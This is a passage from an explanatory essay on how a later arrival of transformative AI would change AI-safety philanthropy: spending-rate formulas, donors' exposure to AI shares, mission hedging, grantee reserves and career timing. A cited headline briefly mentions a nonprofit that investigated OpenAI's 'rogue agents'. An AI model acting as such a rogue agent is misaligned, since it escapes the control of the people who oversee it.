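An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much lower rates. In it, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research will be needed. If they have funded enough by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors get a benefit proportional to the logarithm of their remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies.

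If the model's median date for AGI is ten years away, the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI has still not arrived. With a median around 2050, the rate peaks at about 3%. With a median 100 years away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Donors slow down once the median date has passed because the model uses a long-tailed distribution, so a long wait suggests that the remaining wait may also be long.

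An earlier draft of the model gave no value to money left over when transformative AI arrives. Donors in that draft spent much more in each decade, and in some conditions they spent everything. So the spending rates in the later version are low largely because it treats leftover money as useful. The later version also assumes that donors can turn any sum into research immediately, which makes late spending look better than it is.

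The simple rule can include this effect with one more number, N. Suppose that doubling the fund on the day of arrival would do as much good as doubling the donor's giving for N years before it. The donor then has to budget for the expected wait and, in effect, for up to N more years. The best spending rate becomes:

s = (δ + h) ÷ (1 + hN)

With a 2% discount rate, this gives the following results.

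| N, the value of money at arrival in years of giving | Best rate at a 20% hazard | Best rate at a 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 7% |
| 5 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

If money is useless after arrival, a delay cuts spending by two-thirds. The cut is only about a fifth when N is 20, and the arrival date has no effect on spending when N is 50. Above 50, a donor who expects a longer wait should spend slightly more each year, because the moment when money is most valuable is further away and less likely to come in any given period.

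Donors can only guess at N. Money might become useless because humanity has lost control, because a few people or AI systems own everything that matters, or because the important decisions are already final. Or it might become more useful than ever if it can buy the work of excellent AI researchers. In the 2025 discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, one participant guessed that money would most likely be useless and that donors should therefore give more aggressively.

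### The case for saving

MacAskill expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up research so much that the world changes very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, MacAskill argued that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Forethought presents the conversation as early-stage research.

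One of MacAskill's reasons for saving is that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, since he thinks markets have not priced in transformative AI. But if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, even a hundredfold return is no reason to wait. Returns matter somewhat more in Cook and Corlouer's model, where starting with ten times as much money roughly doubles a funder's expected success, from about 32% to 67%. High returns justify saving nearly everything only if a fund can use a hundred times as much money without wasting most of it.

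Organisations grow slowly today because they have to find, train and manage people. MacAskill thinks that if AI systems could fully replace those people, a donor could pay for an enormous amount of research almost at once. He suggests funding subjects such as defence against engineered diseases, information security, the interpretability of AI models and neglected parts of philosophy. Prices would change quickly as mental work became cheap, so donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". In October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed the same idea in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), and also argued that wealthy donors should consider letting other people direct much of their giving.

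MacAskill still supports giving now to opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, especially those that would help donors give more, and faster, at the crucial time. Critics who saw a draft say he estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas they would give 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, that is about 1.5% of the original budget each year for MacAskill and 9–15% for his critics. At a 20% hazard, MacAskill's rate corresponds to an N of nearly 70, and his critics' rates to an N of between two and seven. This translation is rough because neither side used this formula, but it shows how much more useful MacAskill must expect money to be at the end.

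A delay would weaken his argument from returns. Money that grows tenfold in three years earns about 115% a year, but if the same growth takes ten years, it earns only about 26%. AI shares could also fall with the delay, and the fund might then shrink while the donor waited.

Saving for longer also gives the donor's values more time to drift. MacAskill discusses ways for donors to bind themselves against this, such as irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. A donor might manage without such an arrangement for a three-year wait, but one who may have to wait until 2037 should set it up early, because people with different aims may control the money by then.

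His argument about AI labour could become stronger, because Forethought expects progress to be slower after a late arrival, and donors would then have more time to hire AI workers. But if transformative AI is late because AI spreads slowly and improves gradually, there may be no brief period of bargains to save for.

MacAskill also worries that giving well might depend on learning step by step from real-world experience, which no amount of AI thinking could speed up. In that case, a donor who gave little for ten years would have had very little practice at giving away the money they had saved. Donors who expect a long wait can test this by giving a small amount to projects that rely heavily on AI staff and seeing whether those projects grow faster than others.

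### The case for giving sooner

The main reply came from the grantmaking platform Manifund in August. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argues that future donors' money will grow just as fast as the money of anyone who waits. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees have promised to give away wealth that is already in AI shares, which they could not yet sell.

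Her example is a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. The donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. By then, others who would have given $100 billion a year are giving $1 trillion, so the donor provides about 1%. If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of the total, waiting has reduced that impact by a factor of about 50.

Most of that fall comes from the arrival of new donors, because growth in share prices affects everyone equally. Its size therefore depends on how much the new donors actually give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two share listings. With that figure, the waiting donor would provide about 2.4% of the total instead of 1%, which is still far less than half. The conclusion changes only if the new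 donors give mostly to other causes or delay giving for many years.

Carol N also thinks that organisations need calendar time to find a useful role, build trust inside the team and earn credibility outside it. Early grants give donors practice and results to learn from. Another commenter on the article, Denkenberger, lists preparations that cannot be rushed, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He would start well before AGI because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to its arrival.

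If transformative AI arrived in 2037 instead of 2029, an organisation founded in 2027 would have ten years to mature instead of two, so an early grant could achieve more. But unless the project was very slow, the donor would also have more time to make that grant, which weakens the case for giving early.

Carol N also objects that if donors wait until AI can run their foundations and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, people may already have lost their influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Denkenberger quotes, is harsher: he thinks that by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of money available, and that the best opportunities will be gone in both cases. This argument compares spending before transformative AI arrives with spending afterwards, so it would still apply if AI arrived later. The delay would change only the number of years over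 which donors should spread their money.

As Carol N explains, part of this disagreement is about ethics. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so he cares more than Mowshowitz does about steering towards the best of them. If the choices that decide which future we get are made during the intelligence explosion, saving money for that period makes more sense. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would spend more of the money beforehand.

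### Should existing donors give before the new ones arrive?

In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $48 billion, to a public benefit fund. Even after the company's November listing, money from new donors will take time to reach safety groups, because employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait months to sell their shares and new foundations need staff before they can make large grants.

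Some advocates of fast giving argue that only existing donors can act in time. This depends heavily on transformative AI arriving early. If it comes in 2028, new donors may give away very little before then, and a million dollars given today could be far more valuable than a million from them later. If it comes in 2037, they will have about ten years to hire advisers, learn from their mistakes and fund the same projects that existing donors would fund now.

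Another argument for giving early is that new donors will need organisations to give to. A large foundation can easily expand a group that already has 20 employees and a good record, but it often struggles to start one. Existing donors can start more of these groups now and leave the new donors to pay for their growth. This argument holds even if the wait is long, because the new donors' money depends more on share sales and employees' decisions than on the date of transformative AI.

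The number of organisations able to use the money also matters. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready for the coming money, and that giving it all to them could provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious. He wants people to build a wider range of groups before the money arrives. A longer wait makes this more important, since a political backlash in 2027 could still be hurting the field in 2035.

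Supporters of early giving also point to projects that new donors may avoid. Groups that inspect AI companies, for example, may be unable to take money connected with those companies. That is a good reason for independent donors to fund them, but a weaker reason to hurry. If nobody else will pay for a project later, an independent donor's money will still be valuable then, so the donor should save some for it. With a longer wait, such projects will need support for more years.

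### Small donors and existing grantees

The simple rule does not suit small donors. Someone who gives $10,000 a year has almost no effect on the size of the field, so their second $10,000 does about as much good as their first. They have no reason to spread their gifts evenly over time and should give when each dollar does the most good.

If money is useless after transformative AI arrives and the value of a grant is otherwise constant, a small donor should give now when the discount rate plus the hazard rate is higher than the investment return. With a 7% return and a 2% discount rate, a 20% hazard clearly favours giving now. At a 5% hazard, giving and saving are equally good, so even a slightly later expected arrival would favour saving. The entry of large donors favours giving now, because it lowers the value of later gifts. In the podcast, MacAskill also said that his case for waiting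 is much weaker for small donors. Some opportunities are also limited per person. For example, US law restricts how much each donor can give directly to a candidate, so a donor who saves for ten years cannot make up for missed elections by giving more in the next one.

Large funders have a different practical problem, because the formulas let them change their spending overnight. If a funder's estimate of the hazard fell from 20% to 5%, it would have to cut its grants by about two-thirds at once under the simple rule. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. The same cut would reduce a grant of that size to about $11 million, and the organisation receiving it would have to dismiss people it might need again if the forecast changed back.

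A funder could instead lower its spending rate over three years, for example from 22% to 17%, 12% and then 7%. A $1 billion fund earning 7% would spend about $140 million more over the first two years than if it made the full cut immediately. In return, its grantees would have time to find other donors, and the funder could stop the cuts if the evidence changed. It could protect training and other slow projects while letting short-lived tests of current models end first. Cook's finding about small changes of belief also suggests that a funder could sensibly leave its spending plan alone until its probability of early arrival had moved by at least ten percentage points.

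## What if the delay comes with a fall in donors' wealth?

A slump in AI shares would cut donations to AI safety groups when a longer wait had given them more years to fund. Many of the field's largest current and expected donors made their money from technology companies, and a growing share of it comes from AI. A funder whose assets halved while its timeline lengthened greatly would cut its grants by 84% if it strictly followed the simple spending rule. Donors can limit the damage by selling some of their AI shares before they need the money. Safety groups can hold reserves, look for donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere, and decide in advance what they would cut.

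### Who depends on AI shares?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the couple moved that stake into a non-profit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. Any grants the stake pays for still depend on its price.

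Coefficient's budget has risen with its donors' wealth. When it announced higher spending for 2026, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave away more than $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

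About half of the 2026 total will go to global health charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell. In July, Coefficient Giving raised that commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more money later from Good Ventures and other donors (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It wanted charities to hire and expand before that money came. But it warned that much of the money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive, in which case the charities will have hired staff in expectation of funding they didn't get.

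The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has nearly all its wealth in one company. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, put its stake at about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put it at $167 billion by the end of that year, including $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. The foundation made only about $41 million of grants in 2025, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

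The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* describes a coalition that wants the foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts. Taylor presents the foundation's financial tie to OpenAI as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds.

Anthropic shares will reach charity in three ways. The company has put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three to one. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the prospectus describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The table multiplies the share counts implied by Canelakes's figures by three prices: the 25 November low (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*),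 the sale price, and the 4 December close (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026).

| Commitment | At $73.85 (25 November) | At $83 (sale price) | At $126 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $70 billion | $107 billion |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $59 billion | $66 billion | $101 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |

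The total rose from about $220 billion to about $380 billion in nine days. The Public Benefit Fund's rules could magnify such swings. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the sale price. If the board did so at $124.50, the fund would hold about $148 billion, more than twice its value at $83.

Donors can't yet use most of this wealth. Employees may have to wait until May 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, and the founders until November 2027, though some shares could be released earlier depending on the company's results. If prices collapsed before the shares were released, the donors would have had no chance to sell them first.

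### Did the autumn slump make donors poorer?

In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated how much new money AI would bring to philanthropy. Ransohoff counted about $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. If they gave away 10% a year, charities would receive $37 billion annually.

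The same calculation gives a higher figure after the autumn falls. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). If the foundation still owns 26%, its stake is worth about $325 billion. Adding the Anthropic founders' and employees' shares at the sale price brings the total to about $500 billion, even without the Public Benefit Fund. Donors mostly lost wealth they had only hoped for, since OpenAI had sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion and investors had once expected about $2 trillion for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is less reliable than a market price, because a private company's valuation changes only when it raises money.

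How fast these donors give matters more than what their shares are worth. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues that wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $500 billion would produce $5–7.5 billion annually. If share prices halved but donors gave away 10% a year, charities would get $25 billion annually. Reich worries that much of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for grants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replies that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepts that the average is roughly that high but notes that many accounts could still pay out almost nothing.

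Safety groups that depend on grants today can't wait for this question to be settled. TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for inspecting AI companies just as the case for inspecting them got stronger. That is plausible if the companies, also short of money, cut their own safety teams, but less convincing if the slump stops them from building more dangerous models.

### The combined effect on a funder

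Suppose a funder has 100 units of assets and puts the chance of transformative AI at 20% a year. Under the simple spending rule, it gives away 22% of its assets each year. The table shows how its yearly grants change if its assets halve, its timeline lengthens, or both.

| Assets | Timeline unchanged (22% rate) | Arrival about 1.5 years later (17% rate) | Chance of arrival falls to 5% a year (7% rate) |
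|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 17 | 7 |
| 50 | 11 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The 84% cut is the drop in grants from 22 to 3.5. Halving the assets halves the grants, and the lower spending rate then reduces them by about another two-thirds.

A fall in share prices would not by itself justify such a cut. A three-year investment contraction would probably delay the field by one to two years, as in the middle column. Even that assumption would have been too pessimistic in the autumn of 2026, because the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier while AI shares were falling. A funder that had lost half its money in those weeks should have stayed in the left-hand column and given 11. Using the right-hand column requires separate evidence that the technology has stalled.

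If that evidence did appear, a sudden 84% cut would force many of the funder's grantees to close. The spending rule doesn't count this loss because it values each year's grants separately, as though a donor could dismiss a research team in 2027 and rehire the same team in 2033. Under the old plan, grants would also have fallen to 3.5, because a fund that spends 22% and earns 7% keeps shrinking, but the fall would have taken about ten years. Grantees would have had that time to find other donors, rather than the few months the slump would leave them.

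As with a longer timeline alone, the funder can cut in stages. Suppose it gives 9 units in the first year and 6 in the second, then 7% of what remains each year. If the fund earns 7%, every later year's grants will be 18% smaller than if the funder had cut at once. By the rule's measure, this is as bad as losing another 7% of the fund on the first day. Cutting in stages is worth it if closing and rebuilding the organisations would waste more than that, which seems likely for specialised teams and less likely for work that other groups could easily take over.

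### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value in the situations where a donor's money would be most useful. Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, set out the idea in a 2017 paper, *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. A foundation that fights pollution might buy shares in polluters, since it will want more money if pollution increases. A donor who thinks early AI would be especially dangerous might likewise buy AI shares, expecting them to rise sharply if AI comes early.

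Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. AI shares triple if it comes early and halve if it comes late, so on average they return no more than cash (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). A donor starts with 100 units, and benefits grow with the logarithm of the fund. The best holding of AI shares depends on how much more good a doubling of the fund does in the early case than in the late one.

| Value of doubling the fund if AI comes early, compared with late | Best share in AI companies | Fund if AI comes early | Fund if AI comes late |
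|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Twice as high | 33% | 167 | 83 |
| Four times as high | 75% | 250 | 62.5 |

The last column shows what the hedge costs if AI comes late. A donor with three-quarters of the fund in AI shares loses 37.5% of the whole fund.

A larger fund is also worth more in the late case than it first appears, because the extra money supports more years of work. Under the simple rule, doubling the fund doubles a donor's giving for about 4.5 expected years if the yearly chance of arrival is 20%, but for about 14 if it is 5%. Mission hedging therefore justifies holding any AI shares only if doubling one year's grants does more than three times as much good in the early case as in the late one. William MacAskill might accept that it does, because he thinks money could buy a very large amount of research during an intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly funds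 small research groups over many years probably should not accept it.

The case for mission hedging weakens further when other donors' money is counted. Suppose donors with AI wealth give the field 30 units in a boom and 5 in a slump, while an independent donor gives 10 in either. If benefits are logarithmic in total funding, an extra unit is worth 1/40 in the boom and 1/15 in the slump, about 2.7 times as much. The wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees already gives the field a large mission hedge, so a donor with no AI wealth can help more by having money to give when they don't.

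The hedge also fails if share prices and AI progress move in opposite directions, as they did in the autumn of 2026. A donor who had hedged with Nvidia would have had less money just as the work became more urgent. The choice of company matters too. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% while those of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8%. If AI arrives early, shares may rise only a few months before donors lose the chance to use the money.

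Critics of mission hedging also object that it creates a conflict of interest, because a funder that owns AI shares loses money if the campaigns it supports succeed in slowing AI development. Holding the shares through a charitable foundation stops the donor from getting richer, but the foundation's staff may still want a larger budget. Supporters reply that selling could be very expensive, because AI companies might make up most of the stock market if transformative AI arrived. That would justify keeping some AI shares, but it would hardly justify investing a whole endowment in them.

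Donors who see almost no hope of making AI safe if it arrives early could sensibly make the opposite bet, holding assets that keep their value in an AI slump, such as short-term government bonds. Their money would be most useful after a slump that gives researchers more time.

Most funders with AI wealth can sell some of their AI shares and keep the rest. Suppose a fund has 100 units in AI shares and plans to give 7 a year. It could move 21 units into bonds, enough for three years of grants. If the shares then halved and stayed low, the fund could pay its grants for three years and still have 39.5 units in shares. Without the bonds, it would have to sell shares at the lower price to pay the same grants, and would have 29 units left. In exchange, it would give up any growth in AI shares on about a fifth of its assets. US donors can give appreciated shares to charity without paying capital-gains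 tax, so a foundation that receives listed shares can usually diversify cheaply. The OpenAI Foundation, whose shares are unlisted, would first have to find private buyers.

### Earlier funders that lost their money

#### The Packard Foundation after 2000

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held most of its wealth in shares of Hewlett-Packard, the computer company that David Packard co-founded, and its spin-off Agilent. The foundation's assets fell from about $13 billion at the end of 1999 to about $5 billion at the end of 2002. It cut its yearly grants from roughly $600 million in 2000 to about $200 million in 2003, reduced its staff and narrowed its programmes. Ten years after the peak, its assets were still less than half of what they had been.

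The Packard Foundation gave away a fairly steady 4–5% of its assets, so its grants fell nearly in proportion to its losses. Many endowments soften such falls by spending a fixed share of their average value over three years. If assets halve and stay there, grants fall by 17% in the first year, 33% in the second and 50% in the third, which gives grantees more time to adjust. The fall in computer shares didn't make the work Packard funded, such as conservation and reproductive health, any less urgent, whereas an AI slump might give safety researchers more time.

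#### Venture funds after the dotcom bust

US venture capital investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. In *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (2015), the economist Richard Townsend studied companies outside information technology that shared an investor with internet companies. After the dot-com bust, the non-IT companies' chances of raising more money fell significantly further than those of similar companies whose investors had less money in internet companies.

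These companies might have been worse to begin with. To test that, Townsend compared different investors in the same company and found that those with more internet exposure were less likely to join its next funding round. A good medical company could therefore lose its backing because its investor had bought too many dotcoms. Similarly, a safety group with excellent results could lose a grant because its donor had held too many AI shares. But venture funds have to earn a return, so they may drop a company faster than a philanthropist would drop a grantee.

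#### Grantees after the collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on AI safety and other long-term causes, launched in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had hired people because of a promised grant had to find other money for their salaries.

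After FTX went bankrupt, even grants it had already paid were not always safe. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay the company about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Bankruptcy and fraud made that repayment necessary, so an ordinary fall in Anthropic's share price would not force charities to return money.

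Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it, but it also had less to give. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022, and Open Philanthropy had already reduced that year's planned giving to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. The field's two big funders had made their fortunes in different industries, cryptocurrency and social media, but both lost money in 2022.

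### What can organisations do in advance?

An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on the money it already has. Suppose a safety group spends $6 million a year, has $3 million in reserve and gets 80% of its income from one funder, who stops paying. The table excludes redundancy payments.

| Response | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| No cuts | 7.5 |
| Cut costs by 30% after four months | 9.6 |
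| Cut costs by 30% at once | 12 |
| Cut costs by 50% at once | 20 |

Few groups could save enough to get through a slump without making cuts. After the dotcom bust, IT investment took about three years to recover. If a group's income halved for three years, it would need 18 months' spending in reserve to carry on unchanged. If it also cut its spending by 30%, it would need only about seven months' worth at its original rate. But money held in reserve does no good if transformative AI arrives early, so a group that does urgent work on current models should hold less than one that trains researchers for the 2030s.

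Having several funders helps only if they don't all lose money at the same time. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, told the Associated Press (in an article republished by KSL) that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role. But five donors who all work at Anthropic offer little more protection than one. A group can list its income by the source of each donor's wealth and calculate how much would remain if AI shares halved. Money from a government or from a donor with a property fortune is worth extra effort, even if the grants are smaller.

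Multi-year grants move the risk from the grantee to the funder if the funder pays in advance or sets the cash aside. The FTX grantees had only promises, which proved worthless. A group that receives AI shares directly should normally sell them right away, because it pays salaries in cash and its future donations already depend on AI companies.

Spending on expansion is the hardest to reverse. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already invested in a larger supply of mobile phones for recipients in the hope of a boom in donations. If the boom doesn't come, it can still use the phones more slowly. A safety group that signs a five-year office lease or a long compute contract has no such option. It could instead rent both for short periods and hire some staff for fixed projects, paying more each month in return for being able to stop.

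A written plan for which cuts to make first helps the group act quickly when delay would do the most damage, as the four-month delay in the table shows. The group might freeze hiring when its runway falls below 12 months, end its least valuable project at nine months, and start merger talks at six, while it still has something to offer a partner. The board should agree on these steps before anyone knows whose job is at risk.

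The group needs two versions of the list. If AI shares fall while models keep improving, it should keep testing current systems and postpone theoretical work that would take six years. If models have stalled, it should end those tests first and keep the people whose skills would take longest to replace. In both cases, it should pay for the few weeks needed to publish data, code and unfinished results, so another group can continue the work.

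## How would career and personal choices change?

Most people can do only one job at a time, so they can't spread their bets across several arrival dates as a funder can. Someone who comes to expect transformative AI later should be more willing to choose work that takes five or ten years to pay off. The new forecast will reverse only decisions that were already fairly close, though, and it matters more to students than to people who already hold influential posts. In private life, the people who need to change most are those who planned for early arrival in ways that are hard to undo, for example by saving nothing for retirement.

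### When is a slow option worth choosing?

An option's payoff horizon is the time between starting it and its having most of its effect. The basic calculation reduces the option's value by the chance that transformative AI arrives before then:

expected value = value if it pays off in time × (1 − chance that transformative AI arrives first)

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, gives the example of writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of its value. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its value, so it would have to do two and a half times as much good to match work that takes effect immediately.

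The table gives the same threshold for other payoff horizons, assuming that the chance of arrival is the same every year.

| Years until the slow option pays off | Times as good it must be, with a 20% chance of arrival within five years | Times as good it must be, with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Suppose a person's estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years falls from 60% to 20%, and that a five-year project would do no good if AI arrived before it was finished. A project that would otherwise do twice as much good as a quick alternative becomes the better choice. One that would do three times as much good was already better before the forecast changed, and one that would do only 10% more is still not worth the wait.

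Ord guesses that a person's best five-to-ten-year option stays the best about half the time. This guess depends on how much better that option is than the person's other options. He says it is not uncommon for the best to be several times better than the second best, which would be enough to pass most of the thresholds in the table. He has no data on this, and people may overrate the project they already want to do.

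Early work is also more neglected, and Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If the field grew 15% a year, it would double in five years. If each person's work were then worth half as much, Ord's book would have to be 2.5 times as good as work done today, instead of 1.25 times.

### Choices at different career stages

The non-profit 80,000 Hours gives some of the best-known career advice on AI, and it treats early arrival as a serious possibility. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) suggested that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", whatever cause they work on, but added that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. 80,000 Hours also admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. In an interview recorded in May 2026 and summarised by Qureshi, its co-founder Benjamin Todd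 argued that AI could automate AI research and development within a few years. A reader who expects that to take until the late 2030s can still use the advice on skills and personal fit, but has less reason to hurry.

The right timing also depends on the person. As Qureshi notes, a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage.

#### Students

Students gain most from a later date because their influence is likely to grow for decades. Their usual dilemma is whether to do a doctorate. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* estimated from Metaculus forecasts that the delay from doing one would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled a person's later impact. It also cautioned against taking those forecasts at face value.

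That threshold is too high for a student whose doctoral research is itself useful. Suppose the student would do half as much good each year during a five-year doctorate as in a job. With a 60% chance of arrival within five years, and the same chance each year, 60% of the working years the student can expect before transformative AI fall within the doctorate. The doctorate breaks even if the student's later yearly impact, as a multiple m of what it would have been without one, satisfies:

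0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × m = 1

The required multiple is 1.75, compared with 2.5 for a doctorate that does no good until it ends. It falls to about 1.1 if the chance of arrival is 20%. Even at the higher chance, a student who has finished two of the five years needs a multiple of about 1.4, so people well into a useful doctorate should usually finish it.

The calculation leaves out differences between particular doctorates and jobs, which can be larger than the effect of timelines. According to the same post, researchers can work on the most advanced models more easily in industry than at a university, and a doctoral student may not get to work on anything relevant to alignment. Access to those models matters most if today's methods lead to transformative AI, in which case it would probably arrive early. If transformative AI is late because those methods have stalled, a university may be a good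 place to look for new ones.

Leaving university for an AI job is attractive when companies are hiring, and the experience may become scarce. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta argue in a study reported by Fortune (2026) that junior office work builds expertise that college and graduate school cannot replicate. If companies automate too many junior jobs, they will later lack experienced people for senior ones. Someone who gets early experience now could therefore be valuable in 2037. But a student who expects transformative AI to take a long time also has more years in which they might need a degree, so taking a year's leave, where the university allows it, is safer than withdrawing.

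#### Mid-career specialists

A lawyer, economist or security engineer can often do something useful about AI within months by applying existing skills to it. Moving into a new field takes years of study. A later forecast makes that easier to justify, but people with fewer working years left gain less from retraining. For a 45-year-old who plans to retire at 65, four years of it would take up a fifth of the remaining career. Someone aged 55 in 2026 will be 66 in 2037 and may do more to prepare for that date by training younger people than by changing field.

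An expert adviser in government may influence a decision in the first year, while an official who starts lower down may need ten years to reach a senior position. In the United States, most political appointees leave when a new president takes office, so an appointment made now mainly helps prepare for transformative AI that arrives before January 2029. A permanent civil service post is better suited to a later arrival.

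Founding an organisation can be very worthwhile if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, and a typical new organisation will achieve much less. A founder can reduce the risk from AI arriving early by planning something useful for the first year, such as a short training course, before trying to build a field.

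#### People already in key posts

Someone who leads a safety team at an AI company, or advises a minister on AI, can have an effect now, so a later forecast should change little about what they do this year. The main question is whether to leave for a slower project, and leaving is hard to reverse. If AI is suddenly close in 2028, a senior official who left in 2027 may be unable to get the post back, while a student who abandons a doctorate loses a year or two of work.

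These people should instead plan to stay useful for longer. They can train a deputy, write down what they know, and keep up contacts elsewhere in case their employer loses its lead or funding. If the job gives them little influence, the case for staying is much weaker, because a long wait could mean spending ten years in the wrong job.

### What happened to workers after the dotcom boom?

If transformative AI is late because the investment boom ends, the best evidence on what might happen to people who joined AI companies at the peak comes from France. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers’ Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses government records that link employees to employers from 1994 to 2015. It follows managers, engineers and other professionals who took their first full-time job by the age of 30. The share who started in information and communication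 technology (ICT) rose from 17.5% before the tech boom to 31% at its height.

Hombert and Matray compared these workers with people who started work at the same time in other sectors, adjusting for sex, age and type of occupation.

| First job in ICT | Pay at entry, compared with other sectors | Pay in 2015, compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | Similar or slightly higher | About 6% lower |
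| 1998–2001, during the boom | About 5% higher | About 6% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the bust | About 2% lower | About the same |

The boom group's early advantage had disappeared by 2003, and their relative pay kept falling long after the industry recovered. They earned 4.3% less over the whole period, or about €18,400 in 2000 prices, with later earnings discounted at 5% a year.

The shortfall in wage growth doesn't seem to come from the boom attracting weaker workers. People who had joined before the boom began fell behind by the same amount, and the gap was about as large among the most successful workers as among the least successful. Lost jobs explain little of it either, since even boom entrants who never left their first employer fell behind. Boom entrants were 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to move to a lower-paid job within four years, but this accounts for at most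 0.7 points of their 10.5-point shortfall.

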